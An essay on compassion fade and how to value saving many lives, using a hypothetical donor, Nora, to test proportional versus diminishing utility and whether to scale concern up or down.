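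Some psychologists make the stronger claim that compassion sometimes falls, rather than just levelling off, as the number of victims rises. According to *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation*, several lines of research suggest this. In *Valuing life*, Slovic (2024) writes that the way people value lives shows "profound incoherence", because a life we would protect vigorously if it were the only one in danger loses its value in a larger tragedy.

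Saving more people is always better if each extra life adds some value, even if it adds less than the one before. But if the second life lowers the total value, saving two people is worse than saving one, and someone who acted on this preference would let the second person die even if they could save him without any sacrifice. I doubt that anyone has such a preference. The research seems to show that feelings or donations decline as the number of people grows, but we can't infer from either how people would rank the outcomes.

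### Does the millionth life count less?

Yudkowsky concludes from these studies that no one can picture 200,000 birds, so our feelings can't grow with their number, and anyone who wants to do good has to use the numbers instead. On this view, saving two lives is worth twice as much as saving one. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues also think that in most circumstances "a life is a life", whether it is among the first hundred a rescuer saves or the last.

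We can accept that feelings are a bad guide to large numbers without accepting that the value of saving lives is proportional to the number saved. A person could calculate carefully and still use a utility function in which each extra life saved adds less value. The axioms of expected utility allow both this kind of function and a proportional one. For example, Nora might value saving *n* people at the square root of *n*, so that saving 100 is worth ten times as much to her as saving one.

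Valuing lives by the square root of their number can lead Nora to choose badly when she takes risks on other people's behalf. Suppose 300 patients have a fatal disease. One drug will certainly cure 100 of them, though nobody can tell which. Another has an even chance of curing all 300 or none. Nora values the first drug at √100 = 10 and the second at 0.5 × √300, or about 8.7, so she picks the first. This gives each patient a one in three chance of surviving, when the second drug would have given each a one in two chance. If she valued lives in proportion to their number, the first drug would be worth 100 and the second 150, so she would pick the second, as the patients would want.

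Her function also depends on which lives she counts. If it is the square root of the number of people alive in the world, roughly eight billion, then saving a million people is worth about 999,969 times as much as saving one, because the curve is almost straight over that range. Diminishing value of this kind can't explain why someone would pay the same for eight children as for one. That would require her function to start from zero with each new question, or to count only the people she has saved herself. In the second case, she cares partly about her own record as a rescuer.

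People's giving habits suggest that something like this is common. *Factors impacting effective altruism* (2025), a study of 1,403 Americans that repeated some earlier experiments, found that people like to spread their donations over several charities. Suppose one charity can save a life for $5,000 and another needs $10,000. A donor with $10,000 can save two people through the first charity, but only one and a half on average if she splits the money equally. She might split it because she isn't sure which charity is more effective. If she is sure, splitting makes more sense if she wants to have helped two causes than if she wants to save lives.

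#### The last person alive

The case for diminishing value is stronger when the numbers are very small. Suppose only a few people were left. Many of us would badly want at least one to survive, so that someone would remember what people had made and thought. We'd want a second too, though perhaps not quite as badly, so that the first had someone to talk to. If there were a billion people, one more would matter mainly for his own sake.

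This can also affect choices about large numbers. Suppose we can either save half of humanity for certain, or take a 51 percent chance of saving everyone and a 49 percent chance of saving nobody. Each person is slightly more likely to survive if we gamble, so the gamble is better if the value of saving lives is proportional to the number saved. Most people would probably refuse the gamble, because they care about humanity continuing as well as about each person in it. A utility function can include both concerns.

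The value of saving lives can also grow faster than the number saved. Saving a mother and her baby from a fire does more good than saving one of them and a stranger from another fire, because the mother or baby who survived alone would be worse off without the other. People employ, teach and marry one another, and in a larger population each person is more likely to find someone suitable. But the value can grow more slowly than the number when resources are limited, as in an orphanage with a fixed supply of food, where each additional child means smaller meals for the rest.

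These examples are consistent with the formula for Nora's concern, which adds up welfare rather than people. If the mother and the baby would each have a welfare of 30 if only one survived and 50 if both did, saving one adds 30 and saving both adds 100. So the value of a life varies with how it affects other people's welfare, even though Nora gives every unit of a stranger's welfare the same weight.

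### Multiplying up or dividing down

Suppose Nora reads about a girl who needs an operation and decides she would give $100 to save her. She then reads about a programme that could save a million children, and decides that this is also worth $100 to her. If she wants the value to be proportional to the number of children, she can multiply the first answer by a million, which makes the programme worth $100 million. She could never pay that, but it would be a reason to give nearly everything she has. Or she can divide the second answer by a million, which makes each child worth a hundredth of a cent and means she shouldn't have offered the girl anything.

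Yudkowsky multiplies concern for one person by the number of people. But someone who notices how little she feels about millions of strangers might equally decide that she cares too much about the few who get into the news. Either correction would make her consistent, and proportionality doesn't tell her which to choose, because it fixes only how much a million lives are worth compared with one. Vera, who wanted the foreign aid law but wouldn't give a stranger $100, already counts lives in proportion, with a weight of one in a million. Small and colleagues make a similar point about their donors. Since nobody can say what the correct amount is, the mistake is only that "people care inconsistently," not that they give too much to Rokia or too little to the rest.

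Some evidence suggests that people divide down when they become more consistent, and some suggests that they multiply up. Participants who learned about the effect of identified victims divided down, giving Rokia about as little as others gave in response to the statistics. But this result is hard to rely on because Maier failed to replicate the basic effect. In the study of the three diseases, 28 percent of the students required every treatment to save the same number of lives. Their median requirement was 100 lives for $10 million, while the median student in the larger group required 9,000 for the smallest disease. The students who ignored the size of the disease therefore also valued each life much more highly, as we would expect if they had multiplied up.

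A better argument for multiplying is that we understand more when we think about one person. Nora's feeling about the girl comes from knowing what it would be like for the girl to lose her life. Her feeling about the million comes from a number, and she would presumably feel more if she could meet the children one by one. If so, her concern for the girl is better informed. Someone who prefers to divide can reply that a photograph of one girl also leaves things out, such as the other children the same $100 could help.

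But if dividing down is right and a stranger's life is worth a hundredth of a cent to Nora, she shouldn't get her shoes wet to pull Singer's drowning child out of the pond. Very few people would accept that on reflection, and most would think something had gone badly wrong with anyone who did. Multiplying up is also hard to live with, since there is always another child to save. But Nora could admit that she values the children more than her donations suggest, and that she also values her own comfort a lot. She couldn't use that excuse for walking past the pond to keep her shoes dry.

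#### Seeing the same film a hundred times

Before she multiplies, Nora should check that the same argument wouldn't also support conclusions that are clearly wrong. She might pay $12 to see a film but not $1,200 to see it a hundred times, and that would be reasonable, because all she wants from the film is enjoyment, and her enjoyment fades. If all she wants from saving lives is the feeling it gives her, the same reasoning applies, and she is right to stop paying when the feeling stops growing.

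The comparison isn't quite fair, because the hundred showings are of the same film but the hundred people are all different. A closer comparison would ask what she would pay to save the same man from drowning a hundred times. She might reasonably get bored of saving him, but he would have as much to lose the hundredth time as the first, and if she wants him to live for his own sake, her boredom has no bearing on that.

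So whether Nora should multiply depends partly on what she originally wanted. A modeller who only has to predict her donations doesn't need to settle this, and will probably do best with a model that includes how the charity words its letters. That model won't be a utility function over outcomes, because its predictions for the same outcome vary with the wording.

A foundation that has to spend Nora's bequest can't follow both her answer about the girl and her answer about the million children. If it can still ask her, it could show her the two answers together and ask which one she wants to change. It should also ask the question in more than one form, because the students who ranked the three treatments side by side gave very different answers from those they had given a few minutes earlier.
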